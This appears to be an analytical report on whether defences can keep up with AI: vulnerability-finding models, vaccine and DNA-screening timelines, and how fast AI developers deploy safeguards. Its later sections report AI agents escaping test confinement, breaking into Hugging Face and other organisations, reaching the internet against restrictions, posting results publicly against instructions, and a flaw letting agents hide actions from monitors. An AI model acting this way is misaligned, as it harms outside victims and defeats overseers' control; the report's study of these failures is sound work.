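| Share that each side finds | Defenders fix everything they find | They fix 80% | They fix 12% |
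|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 47 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 80 |
| 99% | 1 | 21 | 87 |

If defenders fix everything, the number of usable flaws rises to 25 and then falls almost to zero, as Garfinkel and Dafoe predict. The number peaks when p reaches 1/(2f). If f is below one half, p would have to exceed 100% to reach that peak, so better searching always helps attackers. The 12% in the last column is the share of Anthropic's reports that maintainers had fixed by November. It is only an illustration, since that share may rise, but at any rate close to 12%, better models for finding flaws would make open-source software less safe.

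Even the first column is less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker may need only one flaw. When each side finds 99% of the flaws, the chance that attackers have at least one that defenders missed is still 63%. But the assumption of independence is too pessimistic, because similar models tend to find the same flaws. This overlap helps defenders if they search first, which is a strong argument for giving them a head start.

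Mozilla believes it is approaching the favourable end of this curve. "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively," it wrote in April. Mozilla argues that attackers used to have an advantage because they could spend months looking for a single flaw that automated tools had missed. If a model can find every kind of flaw that a person can, defenders can find those flaws too, and cheaply. Mozilla had seen no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, and it thinks people can understand well-organised software well enough for the flaws to run out.

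The evidence from Firefox partly supports this. Mozilla fixes the flaws it finds, so searching should eventually make Firefox safer. But Mythos Preview found about 12 times as many flaws as Mozilla had fixed in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6's help, which suggests that Firefox wasn't close to running out of flaws in April. In the autumn, after Mozilla had been searching with a comparable model for about half a year, GLM-5.3 found another way out of the sandbox. It seems to have found the same flaw each time, which might mean that few such flaws remained, or only that one model tends to look in the same places.

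Anthropic also reports that flaws are being rediscovered more often, which fits the idea that the supply is limited. Garrity found that about 1,650 of the 7,349 findings in the public ledger were duplicates, but nearly all of them appeared in the ledger's last update, so they may reflect a change in record-keeping more than a sudden increase. Developers also keep adding to the supply of flaws as they write new code. Mozilla acknowledges that AI-written programs could become too complicated for people to understand and gain flaws faster than anyone can find them.

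Developers can avoid part of the race to fix flaws by removing whole groups of them at once. Mozilla once changed Firefox's design instead of repairing similar flaws one by one. When it later read the records of its AI searches, it found that the models had tried many times to exploit flaws of that kind and failed. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic has also come to think that hunting for single flaws scales poorly. Anthropic searched 25 projects for code that was unnecessarily exposed to strangers. After one of its reports, the developers of OpenSSH, a tool for logging in to remote computers, put about 20% of the relevant code out of reach of people who hadn't logged in.

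Such changes protect against flaws that nobody has found, so defenders do not have to find each one before attackers do. But the changes are slow to make, so work on them has to start well before a threat appears. Mozilla has long been a leader in using Rust, a programming language that rules out many common memory errors, but says it can't stop everything to rewrite decades of older code.

### Why the damage has been smaller than the tests suggest

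Attackers have made little visible use of Anthropic's findings. Garrity linked 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic and found evidence of attacks using only two of them. Many of the fixes may have reached users in time, and attackers may have had easier targets. The count can't include attacks nobody noticed or flaws nobody has published. It is decent evidence that the flaws Anthropic disclosed didn't cause a wave of break-ins in 2026, but only weak evidence of what criminals will do with GLM-5.3 in 2027.

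Hutchins thinks that most criminals have little reason to adopt AI. They can already buy malware, stolen access and spam as services, which are cheaper and more reliable than tools they would have to build with a language model. They also succeed often enough without AI. He cites the security company CrowdStrike, which found that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first access to another machine or a more powerful account. That time had been falling steadily since before ChatGPT came out.

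He is similarly unimpressed by AISI's first results for Mythos Preview. The model took over a simulated company network in only three of ten attempts, even though the network was deliberately vulnerable and nobody was defending it. He estimates that each success would have cost between $8,000 and $42,000, enough for a criminal to hire several people instead.

Hutchins's cost estimate was out of date within months, because by July two closed models were completing the same attack in most attempts, and prices for models of a given skill keep falling. His account of how criminals behave could also stop being true. If they choose whatever is cheap and easy, as he argues, they will start using AI once somebody sells an AI attack service that is cheaper than the alternatives. If he is right, defenders have some extra time, but he doesn't say how much.

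Marcus Hutchins, who writes the MalwareTech blog, warns against buying AI products that merely raise alarms faster. If an attacker needs 29 minutes to spread through a company's network and the company needs 30 to lock the stolen accounts and disconnect the affected machines, even an instant alarm comes too late. Hutchins would rather companies made it harder for attackers to spread, for example by not using administrator accounts to log in to ordinary employees' computers, where an intruder can steal the credentials. A hospital can do this now, without waiting for a scanner's manufacturer to release an update, and it would also limit the harm from flaws that nobody has found yet.

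## Biological defence, and how far AI can shorten slow defensive work

Defences against disease are mostly physical. Somebody has to test a vaccine in people, manufacture the doses and give the injections, whereas a hospital can change how its administrators log in within a day, and Mozilla can send a finished fix to its users over the internet. Biology also favours attackers, for reasons that *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* (Moulange, 2025) takes from a RAND study. A pathogen copies itself, while vaccines must be manufactured, and one vial of a dangerous pathogen costs far less than billions of doses. Attackers can choose among more than 1,500 pathogens known to infect people, and defenders have to stop every pandemic. The defenders' main advantage is that they can work openly, with more money and better laboratories.

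### How long a vaccine takes

The fastest Covid-19 vaccine, from Pfizer and BioNTech, won emergency authorisation 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence became public, according to CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022). CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, funds vaccines against epidemic diseases. The previous record was almost 1,800 days, for mumps in the 1960s. Even at the new speed, 1.6 million people had died of Covid before the first authorisation.

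The full lead time was longer than the 326 days. Scientists had already spent years on vaccines for two related viruses, SARS and MERS, and on the mRNA technology that Pfizer and BioNTech used. After authorisation, most people still had to wait for an injection.

The time was very unevenly spread between steps. CEPI's *Developing pandemic-busting vaccines in 100 days* lists some of the fastest times that any developer achieved:

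| Step | Time | Who achieved it |
|---|---|---|
| Published sequence to vaccine design | 2 days | The US government's Vaccine Research Center |
| Published sequence to first human dose | 66 days | Moderna |
| Start of first trial to published safety data | 63 days | Moderna |
| First human trials to registration | About 7 months | Pfizer and BioNTech |
| Filing the data to emergency approval | 1 day | CanSino |

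CEPI estimates that a vaccine that matched the fastest time at every step would have been ready in less than nine months. Going much faster requires a different kind of approval, because a conventional final trial has to wait until enough volunteers have caught the disease to show whether the vaccine prevents it. Under the *100 Days Mission*, a goal endorsed by the G7 and G20, regulators would first approve a vaccine for the people at highest risk if it produces a strong immune response, before there is evidence that it prevents disease. CEPI allows about five weeks to adapt an existing prototype, eight to test it and one to approve it.

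Prototype vaccines have to exist before an outbreak begins. About 260 viruses from roughly 25 families are known to infect humans, and CEPI thinks that as many as 100 prototypes might be needed to cover almost any threat from them. During Rwanda's 2024 Marburg virus outbreak, according to *Fast-Tracking Vaccine Manufacturing*, health workers began to receive an experimental vaccine within 10 days of the outbreak's declaration, because a candidate was ready and the Sabin Vaccine Institute could supply over 2,700 doses. Vaccinating a whole country would be a much bigger job, but no developer starting from nothing could have had any doses in 10 days.

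Researchers at Imperial College London used a model to estimate that delivering effective vaccines within 100 days would have prevented more than eight million Covid deaths (van Elsland, *Imperial modelling shows 100 Days Mission could have saved 8 million lives*).

Progress has been poor. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (January 2026) calls the target "not yet achievable in many areas". The United States has closed both Project NextGen, which funded new vaccines and treatments, and a network of centres that looked for antiviral drugs. Britain, Germany and France have also cut funding for international health and research. The secretariat's *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0* finds that most candidate products are stuck in phase 1, the first and smallest stage of human trials. The secretariat, which tracks progress towards the target,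 is due to close in March 2027.

### What can be ready before an outbreak

The timing condition needs a small change for defences like vaccines, because part of the lead time can come before the outbreak but the rest can't begin until somebody has identified the pathogen. However early a government starts preparing, meeting the 100 Days Mission's target would still leave about 14 weeks without a vaccine.

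| Defence | What can be ready beforehand | What has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Prototypes, trial sites, reserved factory space | Final design, human tests, approval, most doses |
| Disease surveillance | Laboratories, sampling, data sharing | A test for the particular disease |
| Protective equipment | Manufacture and storage | Distribution |
| Air disinfection | Design and installation | Almost nothing |
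| DNA screening | Rules, software, customer checks | Recognition of dangers nobody has described |

General-purpose defences such as surveillance, masks and cleaner air matter even to a country that can make vaccines quickly, because an epidemic can grow a lot in 14 weeks. Suppose that 100 people are infected when doctors recognise a new disease, and that the number doubles every week. After 14 weeks, it would reach about 1.6 million. If better surveillance had led doctors to recognise the disease two weeks earlier, when 25 people were infected, the number 14 weeks after recognition would be about 410,000. If masks and cleaner air instead slowed the spread so that infections doubled every two weeks, the number would be about 13,000. Real epidemics don't grow this smoothly, so these figures are only illustrative.

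Stockpiles of protective equipment are among the easiest to prepare of the measures that Toner wants during the adaptation buffer. A government can do almost all the work before an outbreak, and then only has to distribute the equipment. Disease surveillance takes more continuous effort because laboratories need staff and samples between outbreaks. The secretariat reports that outbreaks in 2025, including bird flu in American cattle, exposed limited early detection and weak surveillance of diseases that pass from animals to people.

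Cleaning the air has the simplest bottleneck, which is installation. If a country has 50,000 schools, clinics and care homes to equip and its installers can finish 2,000 a month, the job takes 25 months. A better filter would shorten this only if it were easier to fit.

### Four years to screen some DNA orders

Screening is supposed to stop an attack before it starts. A laboratory can order synthetic DNA from a company or make it with a benchtop machine. Suppliers that screen check both the customer and the requested sequence, and responsible companies already do this voluntarily. Gammack, whose own company sells synthetic DNA, points out in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that a supplier may win an order by skipping the checks.

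President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI included rules for screening synthetic DNA orders. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), the US government issued a policy on 5 November 2026 that for the first time requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers that screen orders. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, so it should fully cover those researchers in October 2027, about four years after Biden's order.

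Even then, the policy will have gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed it but noted that it covers only recipients of federal money and exempts sequences shorter than 50 base pairs. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins worried about benchtop machines already in use, which the policy doesn't cover, and about ways of altering pathogens that don't need synthetic DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has to oversee the scheme without enough guaranteed funding. A Senate bill from January 2026 would make every gene synthesis provider screen its orders and customers (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urges Congress to adopt such a requirement.

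Gronvall also objected that the policy applies only in the United States. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have a commercial reason to follow American rules. This is plausible for large exporters, but suppliers without American customers would have no such reason.

Screening is also getting harder. Most systems compare an order with a list of known pathogens and toxins, and Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence so that it looks unfamiliar but keeps its dangerous function. A federal standard was due to switch on 13 October 2026 from judging sequences by what they resemble to judging them by what they do. Eleven days before the change, the promised guidance on how to apply the standard had still not appeared, according to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear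 Playbook* (Ram, 2026).

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what the funder Sentinel Bio hopes to see by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would catch dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Even if the field meets both goals, an attacker might find one of the remaining suppliers, so Sentinel Bio also wants those suppliers to be hard to identify.

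### How near the threat is

The best direct evidence on how much AI helps beginners comes from a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

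The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55% in the other group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish. They struggled most when they had to choose the right DNA fragments, because the models often gave wrong answers. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

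So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the actual rates, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success. After seeing the results, they combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their chances.

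The risk seems more alarming when judged by developers' safety thresholds. Anthropic switched on extra protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help novices to make biological weapons. In *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (2025), Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, took this as a warning that other developers would soon have similar models. Moulange recounts that OpenAI said in June that its coming models would probably give novices meaningful help if their safeguards failed.

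The two kinds of evidence partly concern the same models, since the trial included Claude Opus 4 and gave participants GPT-5 in August. They don't conflict, because Hong and colleagues measured whether people did better at laboratory work, while Anthropic used tests of planning and expert knowledge to judge whether it could rule out a serious risk. The trial's estimate, which ranges as high as 2.62, wouldn't have let Anthropic rule out significant help either.

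The trial is reassuring about beginners in 2025, but it is much weaker evidence about trained biologists, the models of late 2026, or beginners who have learned to use AI well. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst case. It also left out some obstacles, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire the materials.

If Anthropic's finding marks the date when the capability appeared, the timing condition can be applied to DNA screening. The work had begun about 19 months earlier, with Biden's order, and its lead time for federally funded researchers is about 47 months. Nobody has measured the diffusion lag for biology, but the average for general capability is four months:

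> 47 − 19 − 4 = 24 months late

If the trial is a better guide and models of that generation gave beginners little practical help, the danger began later and the delay is shorter. Work on screening began with more than a year and a half of warning, but screening may still arrive too late because it took so long to put in place.

### How much time AI can save

The same advances might help defenders to catch up. Computer engineers have a simple rule for how much a faster part speeds up the whole, known as Amdahl's law after the engineer Gene Amdahl:

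> new time = old time × [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI does half of a 24-month programme ten times as fast, the programme still takes 13.2 months. Even infinitely fast AI couldn't bring it below 12 months.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
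| 25% | 21 months | 18.6 months | 18 months |
| 50% | 18 months | 13.2 months | 12 months |
| 75% | 15 months | 7.8 months | 6 months |
| 90% | 13.2 months | 4.6 months | 2.4 months |

Doubling the speed of 90% of the work saves as much time as making half the work ten times faster. A tool that helps a little with nearly every task may therefore be more useful than one that speeds up a few tasks greatly. The same arithmetic applies to AI companies that hope to automate their safety research.

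Vaccine design is an example of a narrow use. Designing the Covid vaccine took two of the 326 days, so a model that did it instantly would have saved less than 1% of the time. Assuming the stage before the first human dose took 66 days, as it did for Moderna, using AI to make that whole stage ten times as fast would have cut the total to about 267 days. To reach 100 days by working faster, AI would have to speed up work that took at least 69% of the 326 days, which means it would have to shorten the human trials.

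Several steps are harder to speed up in that way. Volunteers typically take 14 to 21 days to show a full immune response. Factories need enzymes, lipids and sterile equipment, and the secretariat reports that manufacturers in poorer countries wait a long time for them. Regulators can review a file quickly, but they can't approve a product before the evidence exists. Workers still have to fit air filters in 50,000 buildings.

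Moulange adds that researchers often publish an AI tool and say it will speed up vaccine development without checking whether vaccine developers need it or can fit it into their work. This problem is easy to miss in the formula, where s stays at 1, meaning no speed-up, until developers use the tool.

### What happened when AI sped up programming

Software is a useful test of this argument because AI has already made one stage of the work much faster. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub as they adopted successive kinds of AI tool. With all of the tools, developers recorded 180% more code changes, but they worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more software. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps did not rise.

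Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that still need people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, and they estimate that these two inputs are very poor substitutes for each other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25). If both inputs had equal weight, unlimited code from AI could raise a stage's output by at most 26% (a factor of 2^(1/3)). Under Amdahl's law, output would double if AI did half the work instantly, so even Amdahl's law may be too optimistic for some defensive programmes.

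*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows the bottleneck moving within a single company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double the number of pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) they completed. The company reached the target after ten months, when each active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as before. The paper's more cautious estimate of AI's own contribution is 1.46 times.

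Each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. The company had set no limits on its engineers' use of AI, so He and colleagues regard the gains as closer to an upper bound than an average.

Maintainers of open-source software received Anthropic's flaw reports much faster than they could write fixes. Vaccine development has a similar backlog of candidates waiting for phase 1 trials, the first tests in people. If AI doubles the number of promising candidates but nobody pays for more trials, more candidates will go untested.

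The size of any gain in biology can't be estimated from these studies. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not apply outside software, and companies had only begun to reorganise around the new tools. Their work does provide good evidence for the narrower point that a very large gain at one stage of a process can produce a small gain at the end.

### Whether AI could shorten trials and approval

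AI may also speed up the later stages, which would raise p. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer expects this to some extent in software. Demirer thinks AI can ease many of the procedures that delay a release, though some bottlenecks are technical tasks that AI still does badly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated reviewers had already gone from checking about 19% of pull requests to about 84%, and the share of changes that engineers later had to reverse didn't rise.

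There are similar plans for vaccines. CEPI wants computer models that predict whether a vaccine is toxic and which immune responses protect people. It also wants to detect a response sooner than the usual 14 to 21 days. The secretariat suggests using AI to design trials and analyse their safety data. Forecasts of where a disease will spread could help researchers choose where to recruit volunteers. Nineteen regulators are testing a shared system with AI translation that lets a company apply to several countries at once. If such methods halved the eight weeks of testing in the 100-day plan, a vaccine could be ready in 10 weeks instead of 14.

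CanSino's vaccine won approval within a day of filing, so faster review alone would save little time in an emergency. Most of the time goes into collecting evidence, and here the comparison with software is weaker. An engineer can run a program to see if it works and quickly reverse a bad change. Regulators would need a lot of confidence in a predicted immune response before approving an irreversible injection for millions of healthy people.

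Regulators can build much of their confidence in a new vaccine before an outbreak. If researchers use AI now to find which immune signals predict protection, and check the findings in ordinary trials, regulators could rely on those signals when a new virus appears. The slow work would then be done when waiting does no harm, but this depends on the trials and prototype vaccines that governments have been cutting.

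Nobody knows how large p and s are for vaccine developers. Moulange suggests measuring them in randomised trials with expert defenders, similar to those Hong and colleagues ran with beginners.

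## How quickly AI developers put safeguards in place

AI developers can sometimes act much faster than vaccine makers, because a new filter on an AI model needs no trial volunteers, factories or installers. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew a model as soon as the US government restricted it, and had better filters ready in under three weeks. Other safeguards have taken months or years. Delays are most dangerous when the threat is loss of control inside a laboratory, because the developer then has no diffusion lag to rely on.

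### Withdrawing and repairing Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only trusted Glasswing partners could use, but has much stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. The US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round those safeguards, and on 12 June it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

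The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. In those 18 days, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The technical work may have taken less time than that, since Anthropic was also reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one did.

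Anthropic doubted that the danger justified the suspension. It says every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'*, the company said nobody had shown it a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic loses money when it suspends a model, so it isn't a neutral judge. But if it is right, the suspension made users very little safer while denying them access for almost three weeks.

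The repair was quick partly because Anthropic had done the time-consuming work before the launch. It already had classifiers running, and in the previous month it had doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards. Z.ai could not have made a similar repair to GLM-5.3 after publishing the model's parameters.

### Protections that take longer to build

Building protections for the first time is slower. Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, about 20 months after its original safety promise, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) dates to September 2023. Building them probably took less than 20 months, because engineers may not have started as soon as the company made the promise.

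Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company's previous model did not require these protections, but the company began putting them in place because it expected that a later model might. Claude Opus 4 therefore had them when it was released.

When Anthropic announced the May 2025 protections, it said they also covered theft of the model's parameters. RAND considered security against the most capable states not yet possible, and developing it could take years. If it does, a developer that starts only when a dangerous model appears cannot have that security ready in time.

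### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped from their confined environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report. The security company CrowdStrike helped check the report's main findings, but much of the account is self-reported.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
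| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Another alert leads to repairs, and testing resumes two days later |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to Hugging Face and begins containment |
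| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model responsible |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish another |
| 20 September | An agent in a training run gains limited internet access |
| 25 September | OpenAI announces a wider pause |
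| 1 October | OpenAI resumes training |

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not which model the agent used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later, OpenAI said the model was one of its own. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

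### Detection time and response time

OpenAI's alert on 19 July came about eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began, and OpenAI started containing the agents less than a day later. This didn't help Hugging Face, which had detected the break-in and cut off the agents within about two days, six days before the alert.

Even the eight-day figure makes OpenAI look faster than it was, because the alert was about its own systems. OpenAI connected the alert to Hugging Face only after the two companies compared findings, and by then Hugging Face had already announced the attack.

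OpenAI also had earlier chances to notice. Its monitoring tool had raised an alert 22 days before the one on 19 July, and a team had seen unauthorised internet use almost eight weeks before. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and did not act on others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know how significant the earlier behaviour was. A more sensitive alarm would not have solved that problem, because people in the company already had important parts of the evidence.

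If staff had stopped the test on 27 June, they would have acted two weeks before the break-in, but that might only have postponed it. After the alert on 5 July, OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. The repairs had fixed the weaknesses responders knew about, but the agents found others.

Confinement may also stop working when a developer trains a more persistent model. IT Brief, a technology news site, describes another OpenAI test in which a model was told to share its results only on the company's internal messaging service. The model looked for a way round the restrictions for about an hour, then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had tried and given up, which may have made the restrictions look stronger than they were.

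Anthropic also disclosed, on 30 July, that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The disclosure came three to four months after the earliest tests, whereas OpenAI announced the Hugging Face break-in ten days after it happened. Anthropic's figure includes the time taken to detect the break-ins, investigate them and decide to publish, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's eight-day detection time.

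OpenAI probably disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack so quickly because the victim had already gone public. Other cases took much longer to come out. CNews' *Создан «стоп-кран» для ChatGPT на случай его выхода из-под контроля* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took over a German programmers' website in the spring, but the public learned of it only in September.

On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) reports that the lawsuit alleges the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times during tests and disclosed only 27 of those cases. No court has ruled on those claims. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that OpenAI denies systematically neglecting safety and says every major developer faces such risks.

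### Safeguards that existed but weren't in use

OpenAI already had some of the safeguards that might have prevented the July incident, but it used them in its products and not in these tests. It had switched off the filters that block hacking requests to measure what the models could do. The tests also ran without the instructions OpenAI gives its coding products to stay within bounds, and without the automatic review that checks risky actions before a model takes them.

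OpenAI later found that giving agents ChatGPT's usual instructions and tools could make them over 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems. It also found that automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records it checked. Both results are preliminary and come from the company's own experiments. If they hold up, OpenAI's slowest step was extending existing protections to its research systems, which it did not treat as urgent until after the break-in.

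By 26 August, 37 days after containment began, OpenAI had extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to research training and tests. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor, so the monitor might do worse on new kinds of misbehaviour.

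OpenAI also set a 30-minute deadline for its monitoring system to notify staff after detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. This rule could prevent a repeat of 27 June, when staff saw an alert and let the test continue.

### The September escape and the pause that followed

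The new arrangements failed on 20 September, when an agent gained live internet access during training that it was not supposed to have. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the training run did not stop automatically as expected, and that staff were confused about whether it should have. OpenAI had allowed 30 minutes for a decision, but staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. That figure excludes any time before the reviewer saw the alert.

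OpenAI's safety case for the training had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. The agent reached it even though the training already penalised this kind of behaviour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the security improvements OpenAI made after July had proved insufficient.

On 25 September, OpenAI announced a pause in training, testing and most other internal use of its most capable models. It promised to resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. Training resumed on 1 October, six days after the announcement. Other counts of the pause's length differ, depending on the start date used. OpenAI says it lasted 11 days, which fits a start on 20 September, when it stopped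 the affected run. The pause lasted five days according to the California lawsuit.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, and some reached the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it found no internet route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

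METR and Redwood said in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every flaw that affected its products' safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI resumed training about three weeks before announcing it on 23 October, so outsiders had no opportunity to question the decision beforehand.

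By November, OpenAI had also installed an emergency stop called Control Room across its research systems. CNews reports that Control Room halts a task within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. The technology site The Register asked how much damage an agent could do in 35 seconds.

Dubach, who summarises the Hugging Face attack on his personal website, adds up Hugging Face's daily totals and gets 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, or about 160 an hour. As a rough guide, the agents would take one or two actions in 35 seconds at that average rate, about 400 in two and a half hours and more than 30,000 in eight days. One action can do serious harm, and agents sometimes work in faster bursts. Even so, OpenAI would gain far more from faster detection and decisions than from cutting the 35 seconds to zero.

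### Holding back a release

A developer can also delay a model's release until its safeguards are ready. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached critical cyber capability, the level above "high" in its safety framework. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August and classified Astra as critical on 1 September. Two days later it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers and limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

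OpenAI released the model 27 days after the warning. Work on some of the safeguards had started earlier, partly in response to the Hugging Face incident, so their full lead time was longer. The delay could protect outsiders from misuse while OpenAI prepared. It gave less protection against loss of control because the model was already inside the company. This is probably why OpenAI also paused some of the internal work.

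Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The company found the problem before customers could use the model, so it could withhold the release without having a fix ready. In November Inc. Russia reported a possible delay to GPT-6.2 Astra as well, though OpenAI had not confirmed any connection with the incidents.

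### Whether safeguards can keep pace with the models

The same lead time is a bigger problem when models improve faster. The table compares the lead times with the growth in METR's time horizons over the same period. The third column uses the recent doubling time of about four months, and the last assumes progress becomes twice as fast.

| Safeguard | Approximate lead time | Growth if horizons double every 4 months | Growth if they double every 2 months |
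|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending access to a hosted model | Same day | Almost none | Almost none |
| Repairing research systems after the September escape | 11 days | 6% | 13% |
| Retraining a classifier against a known technique | Up to 18 days | 11% | 23% |
| Extending existing monitoring to research | 37 days | 23% | 52% |
| Installing a company-wide emergency stop | About 4 months | 2 times | 4 times |
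| Building the May 2025 protections | Up to 20 months | 32 times | About 1,000 times |
| Securing parameters against leading states | Years | 8 times per year | 64 times per year |

Horizons don't measure danger, so these figures are only a rough guide. They suggest that developers can put the first few safeguards in place in response to evidence, provided they already have the monitoring and filters those safeguards depend on. Even if AI progress were twice as fast, a classifier repaired in 18 days would face models only modestly more capable than those it was designed for. If a protection takes 20 months, developers have to start on it long before the model that needs it, as Anthropic did.

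Preventing model theft remains the hardest problem. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the models responsible into restricted storage and said it would tighten access to parameters. It had reported that it shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down another saved version. A company that can overlook a copy of its own model for nine days after containment begins is probably far from able to keep out an intelligence service.

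AI could shorten some of these lead times. OpenAI's agents searched for escape routes during an 11-day pause, and better models should be able to search more thoroughly. Agents suit this work because it is easy to check whether a test agent has escaped. If test agents improve as fast as the models they are helping to contain, this part of the defence might keep pace.

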